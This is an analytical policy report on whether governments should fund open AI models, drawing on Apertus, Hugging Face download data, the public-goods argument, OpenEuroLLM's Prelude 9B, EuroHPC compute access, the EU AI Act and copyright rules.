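Public offices that run open models can keep sensitive documents on their own machines, as Ticino's migration office does with Apertus. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict the foreign processing of critical data. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government took a similar step that July. Taboga argues that such rules should distinguish between a foreign company's online service and its weights running on a government's own computers, because the developer never sees requests sent to a local copy.

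Public administrations may need more than a model's weights. They often need a supplier that promises to protect their data and accepts legal liability, and Taboga points out that a downloaded file comes with neither. An office without its own specialists has to pay a hosting company for these guarantees, so part of the benefit again goes to a supplier.

The difficulties are greater in poorer countries. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI models could qualify as digital public goods, an official label for open software, data and content that meet certain safeguards and contribute to the UN's development goals. No AI system had received the label, but the certifying body was still adapting its rules to AI, so existing models may still benefit the public.

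A United Nations University report warns that people may be free to use a model and still lack the computers, data or skills to do so. It draws on interviews, a workshop and a survey of 37 people, which is enough to identify problems but not to measure how common they are.

### Speakers of small languages

The evidence that small languages benefit comes mostly from individual projects. Mozilla cites a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language. There is hardly any commercial market for such models, so the broadcaster could not have rented one.

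The project's licence lets the communities that provided the recordings keep control of them. A rule that developers must publish all their training data could have discouraged these communities from taking part. Speakers of small languages can benefit from open models and tools but still have good reasons not to give away their own recordings.

A few successful projects can't show how many speakers benefit, or whether a closed model would have served them as well. To answer these questions, researchers would have to compare open and closed models in the same language and find out which ones people use.

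### Downloads and fully open models

Longpre and colleagues have the best figures on how many open models come with the training data that some research requires. Four of the nine authors work for Hugging Face, which gave the team access to its complete weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

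Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025, ahead of American developers with 15.8%. Individual users and international online groups together accounted for more than half. Three groups that mostly compress or repackage other people's models had over 22%. These figures show who published the files, but not who downloaded them or in which country.

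The researchers paid trained annotators to record details such as the developer and the training data for the 200 most-downloaded models of every week, 2,875 in all. In 2022 and earlier, 79% of downloads were of models with published training data. In 2025 the figure was just under 40%, and for the first time more downloads went to models that disclosed nothing about their data. Researchers now have more models to choose from, but for a growing share of them they can't trace a result back to the training data.

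Automatic tests inflate the download counts, because software may fetch the same model repeatedly without anyone needing it. Longpre and colleagues cite a popular program for running models that keeps downloading a small, outdated one for its tests. They reduced the problem by counting only downloads made within a year of the model's creation. Download counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and use it to serve a million customers.

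Many of the most popular files aren't chatbots. Friedman reports in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the leading model in July 2026 had 255 million downloads, 9% of the total for the 3,000 models in the sample. It's a small model that turns sentences into numbers so that software can compare them.

Publicly funded models are hard to find in this evidence. Universities accounted for 9.2% of the downloads that Longpre's team examined in detail for 2025, and nonprofits for 5.4%. Both shares have been stable for years. Neither figure measures public funding, because a university may train a model with a company's money and a company may use a public grant. The data also end in August 2025, a month before the first release of Apertus.

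The OpenRouter studies are even less useful. Nagle and Yue found that companies made every heavily used model in their data, open or closed, so the dollar figures in their study describe the benefits of commercial releases. The Mozilla survey groups all downloadable models together, whether or not they come with their training data.

A fair test of a public model would compare it with what its users would otherwise have used. Nagle and Yue made this comparison for open models in general, with the cheapest closed model as the alternative. For Apertus or Olmo, the alternative would often be a stronger open-weight model that is also free to download, so the saving on ordinary tasks might be close to zero. Any benefit would have to come from what the commercial model lacks, such as published data that other developers can reuse or better coverage of a neglected language, and nobody has yet estimated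 the monetary value of these.

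## Why the public should or should not pay for open models

Companies already fund strong open models themselves, so anyone arguing for public funding has to explain what would be missing without it. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023), an early paper on public AI, suggested that governments could fund and run AI models as a "public option" alongside commercial services. Campaigners usually defend this idea with the theory of public goods, which economists use to explain why markets provide too little of some useful things, such as street lighting and basic research.

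### The public-goods argument

One person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and it's hard to keep people from using it. A club good has only the first property. For example, a television channel can serve one more viewer at no extra cost, but it can shut out people who haven't subscribed.

The file that holds an open-weight model is close to a public good. Anyone can copy it without leaving less for others, and the developer can't take it back. A closed model is closer to a club good, although each request uses some of its owner's compute.

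The argument for public funding has four premises:

1. Once a developer has released a model, another copy costs almost nothing, and the developer can't keep people from using it.
2. The developer therefore captures only a small part of the model's value.
3. Private developers therefore release fewer models, or less of each model, than would be worth the cost.
4. Governments can fill the gap well enough to justify what they spend.

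Suppose a model costs 20 to train and is worth 1 to each of 100 users, so building it would create 80 more in value than it costs. If the developer can earn only 10 from the model, perhaps by selling support, it would lose 10 and so won't build it. A grant of slightly more than 10 would make the model worth building for the developer, and society would gain the 80. Society would gain the same amount if the government instead paid a university the full 20 to build the model.

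Now suppose the developer also sells chips, and releasing the model would bring in an extra 15 in chip profits. It would earn 25 and spend 20, so it would build the model without a subsidy, and a grant would only increase its profit.

Once a company has released a model for free, a public model is worth only what it adds.

| Situation | Value a public model adds | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
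| Nobody else releases a model | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| A company releases an equally good model | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| As above, but ten users need the training data, which is worth 3 to each | 30 | 20 | 10 |

In the last case, at least seven people must need the data for the public model to be worth its cost. It may be cheaper to pay the company to publish its data. If publishing would cost the company 8 in lost advantage over its rivals, the government could offer it 9. The ten users would get the same benefit for less than half the price of a new model, provided the company had the legal right to share the data.

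### When companies release models anyway

The chip seller in the example resembles some real companies. *Open Source* (2026), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that both the United States and China see open models as a way to spread their hardware and cloud services. Huawei, for instance, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. A country that adopts the free model may come to depend on the paid services sold with it.

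People who only want good weights therefore have little reason to ask for public money now. Tan and colleagues reply that companies don't share their training data and can stop releasing models at any time. They cite a report that Llama 4 will be Meta's last Llama model, and point out that Alibaba withdrew the free version of its coding tool, Qwen Code, in April 2026.

The Alibaba example is weak, because ending a free service doesn't take away weights people have already downloaded. Meta's retreat is more relevant, but it hasn't left a shortage of open-weight models, since Moonshot and DeepSeek have released strong ones. The public would have a serious problem if most of these companies stopped releasing open weights at around the same time, perhaps because it was no longer profitable or because governments banned it.

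Public funding could insure against this. Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, thinks Britain could sensibly aim for AI good enough for a bank or an oil company to use if it lost access to an American model, as Anthropic's foreign customers briefly did in June 2026. But a company can already protect itself against a sudden ban by keeping a copy of an open-weight model. A public team would be more useful if nobody released new open models for a long time and the existing copies were going out of date. How much that is worth depends on how likely such a gap is and how long it would take to put together a team after it had started.

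The argument about training data is stronger, because companies have lasting commercial and legal reasons to withhold that data. This argument supports public funding for fully open models, but not for open-weight models in general.

Nobody knows how many people need a fully open model. Tan and colleagues report that in late January 2026, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million downloads a month, compared with 900,000 for the fully open Pythia models and 170,000 for Olmo 3 7B. Most people who download a model evidently don't insist on seeing its data. But these figures don't count developers who reuse only the data, and one research group that needs the data may benefit more than thousands of people trying a chatbot.

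Publicly supported models can also be very popular. The nonprofit LAION used public supercomputers to train CLAP, a model that links sounds with text and had 14 million monthly downloads. Tan and colleagues take its success as evidence that public support can help groups like LAION match private developers. That may hold for small, specialised models, but a competitive chatbot costs far more to train.

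### Weights that people can't run

Tan and colleagues think that even a steady supply of free weights would not be enough. They compare open models to a library whose books are free, but whose catalogue is so large that readers need to hire a guide to find anything. The books are still a public good, but only people who can afford a guide get much out of them. Using a large model likewise takes chips and engineers, and someone has to keep improving it after release, so they want public money for more than training. Tan works for the Public AI Network and Current AI, which promote or fund this kind of work.

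Some projects already provide such access. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit, uses donated computing time from several countries to let people run public models for free. It is the main host for Apertus. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States gives researchers shared access to open-weight models, including their internal calculations.

The public-goods argument doesn't cover inference, because a chip working on one person's request isn't available for somebody else's, and the host can turn people away. Commercial hosts already run popular open models and compete on price. A government could still subsidise inference out of fairness to people who can't afford it, but it would have to weigh that against other ways of helping them.

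Some uses have a better claim to public support. A model with few users may not attract commercial hosts, and researchers can't look inside a model through an ordinary API. A public host could also ask its users for permission to publish their conversations. These would be a public good, and companies now keep such data to themselves.

Training is a one-off cost, but the cost of inference grows with the number of users. The UK government's *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026) values 160,000 GPU hours on public supercomputers at just over £500,000, or a little more than £3 an hour. At that rate, running one eight-chip server continuously would cost about £220,000 a year, and a national service would need many. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Meta and similar companies would benefit from subsidised inference too.

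### A fully open model near the frontier

*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) sets governments a more ambitious goal, which is to ensure that there is always at least one fully open model with abilities close to those of the best commercial ones. This "capstone model" would be permanently open and under democratic control, and other developers could build smaller, specialised models on top of it. Governments would have to pay for inference over the long term as well as for training. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the white paper, and Open Future supported it.

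The white paper also advises governments to stay out of the commercial race, because a new public model could quickly become obsolete. It's hard to see how a government could follow this advice and still meet the goal of staying close to the frontier, since the companies in the race determine where the frontier is.

Sieker and colleagues don't estimate what a capstone model would cost because, they say, the economics depend on local conditions. The main Apertus run provides a rough guide. The table applies that run's efficiency to two other models and uses the British price per hour.

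| Scale of training run | Operations | GPU hours | Cost of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 million | £19 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.2 million | £29 million |
| GPT-5 (speculative estimate) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 63 million | £196 million |

Many governments could afford one of these runs. Staying near the frontier is much more expensive. Sieker and colleagues cite an estimate that spending on training runs has grown 2.5-fold a year. If a government trained one model a year, starting at the scale of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and keeping up with that growth, it would spend £29 million in the first year and £1.1 billion in the fifth, for a total of about £1.9 billion over the five years. If costs grew only 1.5-fold a year, the total would be about £380 million. These figures exclude staff, data, failed experiments, post-training and inference.

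More compute might not be enough either. Apertus used about two-thirds as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, yet by one estimate it launched two years behind the best American models. A government that paid only for a bigger training run could get another model with the same weaknesses in data and post-training.

An open model also benefits people outside the country that funds it. If only 5 of the 100 users in the example live in that country, its residents pay 20 and get benefits worth 5. The Swiss public paid for much of Apertus, but AI Singapore could build a version of its own model on Apertus for free. Each government has a reason to wait for another to pay, so governments may underfund open models much as companies do.

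They could avoid this by sharing the cost. Sieker and colleagues describe proposals for a "CERN for AI", a central laboratory that would work with universities and industry, and an "Airbus for AI", which would pool European resources. Tan and colleagues argue that Europe has suffered without such an arrangement. Separate projects for Swedish, Finnish, Italian and other languages split the public compute, and none had enough to train a frontier model.

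### Funding adoption instead

The Tony Blair Institute thinks governments outside the United States and China should focus on using open models. It says building national models from scratch is "often an inefficient use of resources", because the models soon fall behind and most of the economic value comes from how people use them. It recommends spending on shared software, good datasets, tests for particular industries and the skills needed to adapt models. It also wants governments to favour open standards when they buy technology.

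Ukraine is taking this approach by fine-tuning Google's open-weight Gemma to make a national language model, according to the paper's foreword by Oleksandr Bornyakov, the country's acting minister of digital transformation. He argues that sovereignty means owning the adaptation, which Ukraine can do without training a model from scratch.

Much of what the institute recommends would also be a public good. Anyone can copy a cleaned dataset or a software library, and these often stay useful longer than a model. They can also be cheap. According to Sieker and colleagues, France's national AI strategy committed €32 million to the widely used machine learning library scikit-learn and related tools. That would roughly cover the chip time for one run on the scale of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

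Neglecting shared software can be dangerous. In 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a small open source program that records what software does, put governments and banks around the world at risk. The Tony Blair Institute uses the case to argue that every country's AI plans depend on software that somebody has to maintain.

Grants that help individual companies adopt AI are harder to justify. A company keeps whatever it saves by using AI, so it already has a reason to pay for the installation. The public-goods argument supports funding tools that every company can use, but not subsidizing each company's adoption. Grants for public offices are easier to justify, because the government is the customer and taxpayers get the savings.

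The adoption-first approach also assumes that somebody else will keep releasing good models. If Google stopped developing Gemma, Ukraine could move its work to another open-weight model, though the switch would take some work. It would lack a good replacement only if most companies stopped releasing such models. But adapting Gemma doesn't reveal what data Google used to train it, so the approach can't help people who need a fully open model.

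For most countries, adaptation seems the better use of a limited budget. Shared tools and data would be useful whichever model turned out best, and a country that wanted full openness could contribute to a joint project instead of training its own model.

### Waste, political control and crowding out

Tan and colleagues accept that public technology projects can be slow and badly managed, but point out that governments also paid for GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope. These examples show that public projects can succeed, but not how often they do. Delays also matter more for AI models than they did for Hubble. The telescope worked for decades after astronauts corrected its faulty mirror three years into its mission, but a model that arrives three years late is of little use.

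The authors also write that more public investment is "very unlikely to hurt". It would hurt if the money could have done more good in a hospital or a school. Elsewhere in the paper they make a more modest claim, which is easier to accept. They want the money that governments already spend on AI, for example when buying it from companies, to serve the public better, and they don't insist that governments take money from other priorities.

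Public compute can also go to waste. Sieker and colleagues support public compute, but complain that governments often build it without knowing who needs it or what for. They want a survey of demand before any large project.

Public funding also raises a worry about political control, because a ministry that pays for a model could press its developers to avoid embarrassing subjects or favour the government's view of history. Full openness offers some protection, because outsiders can inspect the training data and make a different version. One proposal would put the developer in an independent institution, a "British AI Corporation" modelled on the BBC.

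Independence doesn't guarantee steady funding, though. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes how Britain's plan for a supercomputer in Edinburgh led to a long argument between the Labour government and its predecessor over whether anyone had set aside the money. A capstone model would need money every year, through many changes of government.

Public spending can also crowd out private spending, replacing something companies would otherwise have paid for. The chip seller in the example earned 10 from its model and 15 from extra chip sales. If a free public model took away the 10, the remaining 15 would not cover the cost of 20, so the company would stop and taxpayers would be paying for something they used to get for free.

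This is unlikely to happen to the strongest open-weight models while public ones are so far behind. Nonprofits such as Ai2 are more exposed, because they compete with public projects for the same users, staff and donations. But public teams may also lead private developers to release more, by publishing data and code that those developers can build on.

Governments could regulate instead of paying. Tan and colleagues answer that rules can prevent harm but don't give anyone a usable model. This argument is good on access but weaker on training data, because a law could require companies to disclose more about their data. That would cost taxpayers much less than training a new model, but some companies might respond by no longer releasing their weights.

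### What current schemes pay for

Current AI is the largest recent attempt to share the cost between countries and donors. According to *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025), it began at a Paris summit in February 2025 as a foundation for creating "public goods" in AI. The French government contributed €100 million, and other backers include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and Salesforce. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that commitments have passed $400 million and that the organisation hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

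Current AI has just begun spending, and its first grants came to $3.2 million, less than 1% of the commitments. It has also published a catalogue of open AI projects to show where the gaps are. The first version describes 421 products in detail, including 85 models and 50 datasets, according to Willison (2026).

Stanciuc asks whether Current AI can out-build companies that give their models away, but it may not need to. Current AI could add something new even with a modest budget if it pays for things those companies neglect, such as data in languages with few wealthy speakers. A general chatbot would be riskier, since chip time alone would use up roughly all of the $2.5 billion target, according to the five-year estimate above.

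The UK's offer to open source developers in June 2026 was much smaller. The government set aside 160,000 GPU hours for the best projects from a hackathon, a short programming competition it ran with Nvidia. Each project gets 10,000 to 20,000 hours (Alford, 2026, *Open Source AI Builder Pack*), so the total can support 8 to 16 projects. The government also offers mentoring, and Mozilla's charitable foundation provides a £10,000 stipend.

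The winning projects are applications. One helps Londoners find libraries and polling stations, and another looks for patients overlooked on hospital waiting lists. The whole fund is less than 3% of the GPU hours used in the main Apertus run, too little to train a large model. But it fits the adoption-first approach, and other cities and hospitals can copy the tools if they work.

British startups have access to far more compute through Sovereign AI, a £500 million government programme for domestic AI companies. It received more than 200 applications in three months, for a total of over 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is over 400 times as much compute as the open source fund has to give, though the startups won't necessarily get it all.

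The public can also fund research through grants. Oxford and University College London will share up to £60 million to develop cheaper, open source AI (Young, 2026, *Oxford and UCL to lead £60m drive to make AI cheaper*). This could be a better investment than a single model, because a method that halves the cost of running AI would help the users of every model and would still be useful after today's models became obsolete.

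Most of the British public money for compute goes into the machines. The first stage of the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, cost £250 million, and the government has promised more than £1 billion to expand it. Salmon notes that the machines are for companies and public bodies as well as universities. Public money for compute therefore doesn't necessarily produce open models.

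Canada is supporting software that makes existing models easier to use. In September 2026, the Montreal research institute Mila and Mozilla announced a free package that a hospital, charity or small company could install on its own machines. A manufacturer might use it to draft reports and search its manuals without sending documents elsewhere. The partners will also publish an open standard, so users can replace one part of the package without changing the rest.

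The project starts with $5 million, and Hypertec, a Canadian computer company, is adding $1 million. In its announcement, Mozilla emphasises the Canadian government's support but doesn't make clear whether the government or Mozilla provided the $5 million. The package addresses the operational problems developers reported in Mozilla's survey, but it won't produce a new model or reveal how companies trained existing ones.

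### Releasing what the public has paid for

Many campaigners want to require anyone who develops a model with public money to release it openly. Sieker and colleagues come close to this, saying developers should publish the weights, design and documentation under open source licences, and share the training data where possible. They would also require teams that use public computers to serve public goals such as openness.

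The economic argument for the rule is that once the public has paid to train a model, extra copies cost almost nothing, so restricting them wastes some of the model's value. If the developer in the example let only half of the 100 users have the model, the public would lose 50 and save nothing. People would also object to paying for a model through their taxes and then again as customers.

However, the rule can make a model more expensive to fund. The developer in the example needed a grant of 10 to break even. If publishing its data would also cost it 8 in lost business, it would need 18. The larger grant is still worthwhile if the data is worth 30 to other people.

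A funder can reasonably demand full openness when the public pays for everything. That demand is less reasonable when a startup gets a tenth of its compute from the state, because the startup would probably turn the offer down. The funder could instead ask for something smaller, such as a cleaned dataset or one of the startup's older models. Any openness requirement also needs exceptions for private data, such as patient records, and for models that fail safety tests.

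Sieker and colleagues want people who benefit from public AI to follow similar principles in what they build with it. A licence can require people to share their improvements and still count as open source. If it also required them to serve a public purpose, the model would no longer meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires licences to allow any use.

Stinckwich and colleagues recommend that funders look at results as well as licences, and renew funding partly on the basis of regular reports about what a project has achieved. This would discourage developers from publishing a model to satisfy their grant and then abandoning it.

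The words "where possible" could let a developer publish its weights but withhold its data, even though the public has most reason to pay for the data. Before training starts, funders can reduce this risk by agreeing with the developer on which datasets it will use and which it will publish. Afterwards, it may be too late to get permission from the people who own the data.

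## Obstacles in the European Union

The European Union is paying for a fully open language model through OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and supercomputing centres. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague leads it with AMD Silo AI, a Finnish company owned by the American chipmaker AMD. The three-year project began in February 2025. At the launch, Hajič hoped its models could compete with those available when the project ends, according to Charles University.

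The organisers told Fortune (2025) that they might have an intermediate model within a year. The first official model, Prelude 9B, came out in early December 2026, after 22 months.

### What Prelude 9B includes

According to OpenEuroLLM's announcement, *Prelude 9B*, Prelude has 9.1 billion parameters and the consortium trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training compute, that took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 1.2 million GPU hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. The team used 1,024 A100s on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna.

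The training text covers 35 languages, but English, mathematics and code make up 80% of it. The other 34 languages share about 2 trillion tokens, an average of 60 billion each. Apertus was trained on about three times as much non-English text.

The consortium also built its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, to suit European languages. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reports that in a test on Wikipedia articles in 38 languages, the tokenizer used 2.12 tokens per word, compared with 2.31 for a smaller version. The same text therefore takes about 8% fewer tokens to process, though this doesn't make the answers more accurate.

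OpenEuroLLM published the weights, code, settings, training logs and test results under the Apache 2.0 licence. It also released checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. If the finished model gets Norwegian names wrong, researchers can test the checkpoints to find when the mistake first appeared.

The consortium has released the data for the main phase of Prelude's training but is still packaging the data for the final phase, which covered about 2 trillion tokens. Until it finishes, nobody else can repeat the whole run, so Prelude isn't yet a fully open model.

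Prelude is also only a base model. It can't hold a conversation and hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. The consortium promises a post-trained version within weeks.

OpenEuroLLM ranks Prelude among the strongest of the open models it tested on multilingual benchmarks, and describes it as broadly competitive in English with fully open models of similar size. The consortium chose which models to compare, and a good result among small open models still falls far short of Hajič's original goal. OpenEuroLLM has started training a model with 32 billion parameters. If it also trains on 10 trillion tokens, it will take about three and a half times as much compute as Prelude.

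### One budget and twenty partners

The budget for building the models is €37.4 million, according to Kowatek's *Open source LLMs hit Europe’s digital sovereignty roadmap*. The EU contributes €20.65 million of it, according to *OpenEuroLLM*, a page from STEP, the EU's platform for strategic technologies. Other reported totals are €52 million, in The Next Web (2025), and about 860 million crowns (roughly €35 million), in Sedlák's Czech article *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*.

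Divided equally, €37.4 million gives each partner about €620,000 a year, enough for six people at an illustrative annual cost of €100,000 each. The whole project could employ about 125 people, a respectable number for an AI laboratory, but they would work for 20 organisations in at least nine countries. Each organisation has its own managers and other projects, and the partners have to agree on matters such as which data to use.

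The EU also pays only part of each partner's costs. *OpenEuroLLM*, a set of slides by Hajič (2025), lists co-funding of 25% or 50%, which fits the EU's overall share of 55%. The partners have to get the other €17 million or so from national governments or their own funds. The Czech education ministry, MŠMT, is one contributor.

A large consortium also has advantages. It brings together people who know the languages and people who run the supercomputers, and it may avoid the duplicate work of several smaller projects each building the same tools. Peter Sarlin of AMD Silo AI made this case to The Next Web, contrasting OpenEuroLLM with "many small, fragmented projects".

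But Europe still has several such projects. European supercomputers also supported EuroLLM-22B, which the University of Edinburgh presents as a success for the network, and the Latvian company Tilde built a 30-billion-parameter open model with European Commission funding. Both models have more than twice as many parameters as Prelude. Parameter counts are a poor guide to quality, but these models at least show that a project doesn't need 20 partners to train a large model on Europe's public machines.

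### Supercomputer time by application

OpenEuroLLM's grant doesn't come with enough compute to train its models, so the consortium has to apply for it separately.

| When | GPU hours | Supercomputers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, for one year | 1.5 million | LUMI (Finland) |
| May to November 2025 | 3 million | Leonardo (Italy) |
| Awarded December 2025 | Over 10 million | LUMI, Leonardo, Jupiter (Germany), MareNostrum 5 (Spain) |

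OpenEuroLLM (2025) reported that the first award came through a Finnish call for proposals and that the third made OpenEuroLLM the first AI project with "strategic access" to several European centres. At an illustrative $2 per GPU hour, the third award was worth about $20 million, almost as much as the EU's cash contribution.

Hajič still named compute as the main difficulty three months later, in OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026). He said the project faced significant challenges, "especially in securing more compute for creating the final models".

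OpenEuroLLM's awards total at least 14.5 million hours, compared with a little over 10 million for Apertus and related Swiss research. But an hour on LUMI or Leonardo provides less computation than an hour on the Swiss machine, because their chips are older. The Swiss team also worked with the centre that owned the machine it used, while OpenEuroLLM received its largest award ten months into a three-year project.

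The 3 million hours on Leonardo in 2025 could have covered Prelude's main training run twice, so a shortage of hours doesn't fully explain why it took so long. The team first had to run experiments to decide what to train. It trained a range of 2-billion-parameter models on 4 trillion tokens each to find the best mix of languages. By the rule of thumb, each one took almost a tenth as much compute as Prelude.

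The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) buys these supercomputers with EU and national money. It controls 35% to 50% of each machine's capacity, according to PRACE, a partnership of European computing centres. Users pay nothing for this time, but they have to submit an application for review.

Companies have three access routes. The smallest lets beginners try a machine within two working days. The middle one offers up to 50,000 GPU hours over at most three months, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. That is about 4% of what Prelude's main run needed. Companies that need more must use the large-scale route, which gives access for at most a year, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*. Universities and EU-funded projects apply through a separate call, in which EuroHPC JU warns that some machines may be unavailable because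 of high demand.

A large award can also come with a monthly limit. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, reproduces an example in which a project on MareNostrum 5 can use at most 339,000 GPU hours a month. A team running 1,024 GPUs day and night would need more than twice that.

Strategic access avoids many of these limits, but AI projects compete for it with other EU priorities. The EuroHPC JU board has committed half of the strategic access resources to Destination Earth, a programme that simulates the planet's weather and climate.

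These rules make sense for a shared scientific instrument, because reviewers can reject weak proposals and time limits stop one group from occupying a machine for years. But the rules suit a chemist who needs 20,000 hours for one simulation better than a team that has to train a series of models, each building on the last.

### Machines built for science

The EuroHPC regulation, published on EUR-Lex, lists weather forecasting, new materials and drug design among the uses of supercomputers. Scientists typically submit a job, wait in a queue, collect the results and free the chips for the next user. Training a model fits this pattern fairly well, because a team can save a checkpoint when its time runs out and continue later.

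Awards of time on public machines don't suit serving a model to the public. A chatbot needs some chips at all hours, more when demand rises, and a secure connection to the internet. It needs these for as long as people use it, which a one-year award can't guarantee. OpenEuroLLM could therefore train an excellent model on public machines and still depend on companies or donors to run it.

The machines also differ in their chips, with Nvidia chips in Leonardo and AMD chips in LUMI. Kubíček points out in *Trénování jazykových modelů na evropském superpočítači LUMI* that most guides to training language models are written for Nvidia chips. A team that wins time on both machines has to make its software work on both. OpenEuroLLM spent part of its first year on this, partly to avoid depending on a single machine. It also put shared copies of its datasets on three supercomputers so that its partners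 wouldn't each have to store their own.

### Salaries

Universities usually pay staff on fixed scales and can't offer them shares. American AI companies have offered some senior researchers pay packages worth millions of dollars a year. Paying one person €5 million a year would use 40% of OpenEuroLLM's annual budget.

Short contracts make recruitment harder. The project's funding ends in early 2028, so it can't promise anyone a job beyond that date. People who learn to train large models on public supercomputers also gain the skills that companies want.

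It's hard to tell how much this has slowed OpenEuroLLM. Its first-year report names compute as the main challenge and doesn't mention pay. Some researchers accept less money so they can publish their work, and the companies in the consortium don't have to follow university pay scales.

### What the AI Act asks of open models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ training operations as a rough threshold for counting a text-generating model as general-purpose. Training Prelude took about five times that many.

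The Act exempts open source models from some of these duties. For a model to qualify, its developer must let people use, change and share it freely, and must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. The Commission's guidelines also rule out models that the developer charges for. The exemption doesn't require developers to publish their training data, so many open-weight models can qualify.

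Models with "systemic risk" lose the exemption and face further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

| Duty | Closed model below 10²⁵ | Open source model below 10²⁵ | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
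| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

The exemption saves a project like OpenEuroLLM little work, because a fully open release contains most of the documentation anyway. The summary of training data should also be easier to write for a team that is publishing the data. According to *Prelude 9B* (Cornelißen, 2026), Prelude's model card already includes such a summary.

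The threshold matters more for campaigners who want a fully open model near the frontier. Prelude and Apertus are both below it, but a training run on the estimated scale of GPT-5 would exceed it more than sixfold. The developers of such a model would have to assess and reduce its risks. This is reasonable because they can't take back the weights after release, but OpenEuroLLM would have to hire specialists to do the work.

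The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect in July 2026. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This gives a public office that builds such a system on Prelude more time to prepare, but it doesn't change OpenEuroLLM's duties on copyright and training data.

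### Copyright and training data

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which involves copying works so that software can analyse them. Research organisations may copy works they have lawful access to for scientific research, and copyright owners can't opt out. Everyone else may copy works for any purpose unless the owner has opted out. On the web, the opt-out has to be readable by software, for example in a robots.txt file.

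OpenEuroLLM doesn't fit neatly under either exception. Universities do much of the work, but the consortium includes companies, and anyone may use Prelude commercially. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. Relying on the research exception and ignoring opt-outs would therefore be risky for the consortium.

Respecting opt-outs removed only a small share of Apertus's training text overall, but losses can be larger in small languages. If a language has only three national newspapers and two of them opt out, a developer may lose much of the best text in that language.

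Neither exception gives developers a general right to republish what they have copied. The Apache licence doesn't give them that right either, because it covers only rights that the consortium holds, and a newspaper keeps the copyright in an article that ends up in a dataset.

A developer can publish a list of web addresses instead and let others collect the pages, but pages change and disappear. It can also use only text with permissive licences. OpenEuroLLM helped to build MixtureVitae, a dataset of this kind, and reports that it matches or beats strong datasets with less permissive terms, such as DCLM. Yet the announcement of Prelude lists DCLM among the sources, but not MixtureVitae. Permissive data may be good enough for experiments but too scarce for a model that needs 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages.

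The consortium has also worked with the EuroLLM project on a large synthetic dataset, because many European languages have too little text on the web. Synthetic text helps with the shortage, but it may carry over mistakes from the model that generated it.

The strict rules are an advantage for some users. Cornelißen points out that published data matters to companies that have to check where a model's training data came from and whether it was used legally. Hajič argued at the launch that full openness would let the project prove that it complies with EU law.

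### AI factories and gigafactories

The Commission is responding to the shortage of compute mainly by building more. An AI factory is a supercomputing centre equipped for AI, with staff who help companies and researchers use it. By June 2026 there were 19 in 16 countries, with 13 smaller branches and a total investment of €2.6 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026).

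Some of the new supercomputers are not ready yet. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* shows that its board approved the supplier for LUMI-AI in the summer of 2026 and a tender for another AI supercomputer, PIAST, that autumn. LUMI-AI should have about ten times the AI performance of LUMI, according to IT4Innovations' *Czech Republic Gains Access to One of Europe’s Most Powerful Supercomputers* (2026).

The gigafactories would be much bigger. On 30 July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven. EuroHPC planned four medium-sized sites, which would grow from at least 25,000 advanced chips to 75,000, and three large ones, which would grow from 40,000 to 100,000. The sites should be operating by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

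News reports gave very different figures for the cost. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reported €10 billion in funding, while Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, gave a total of €30 billion, with only about €1 billion committed. The figures are compatible:

| Source of money | First phase | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
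| EU | €1 billion, committed | €4 billion, if the next EU budget provides it |
| Member states | At least €1 billion | At least €4 billion |

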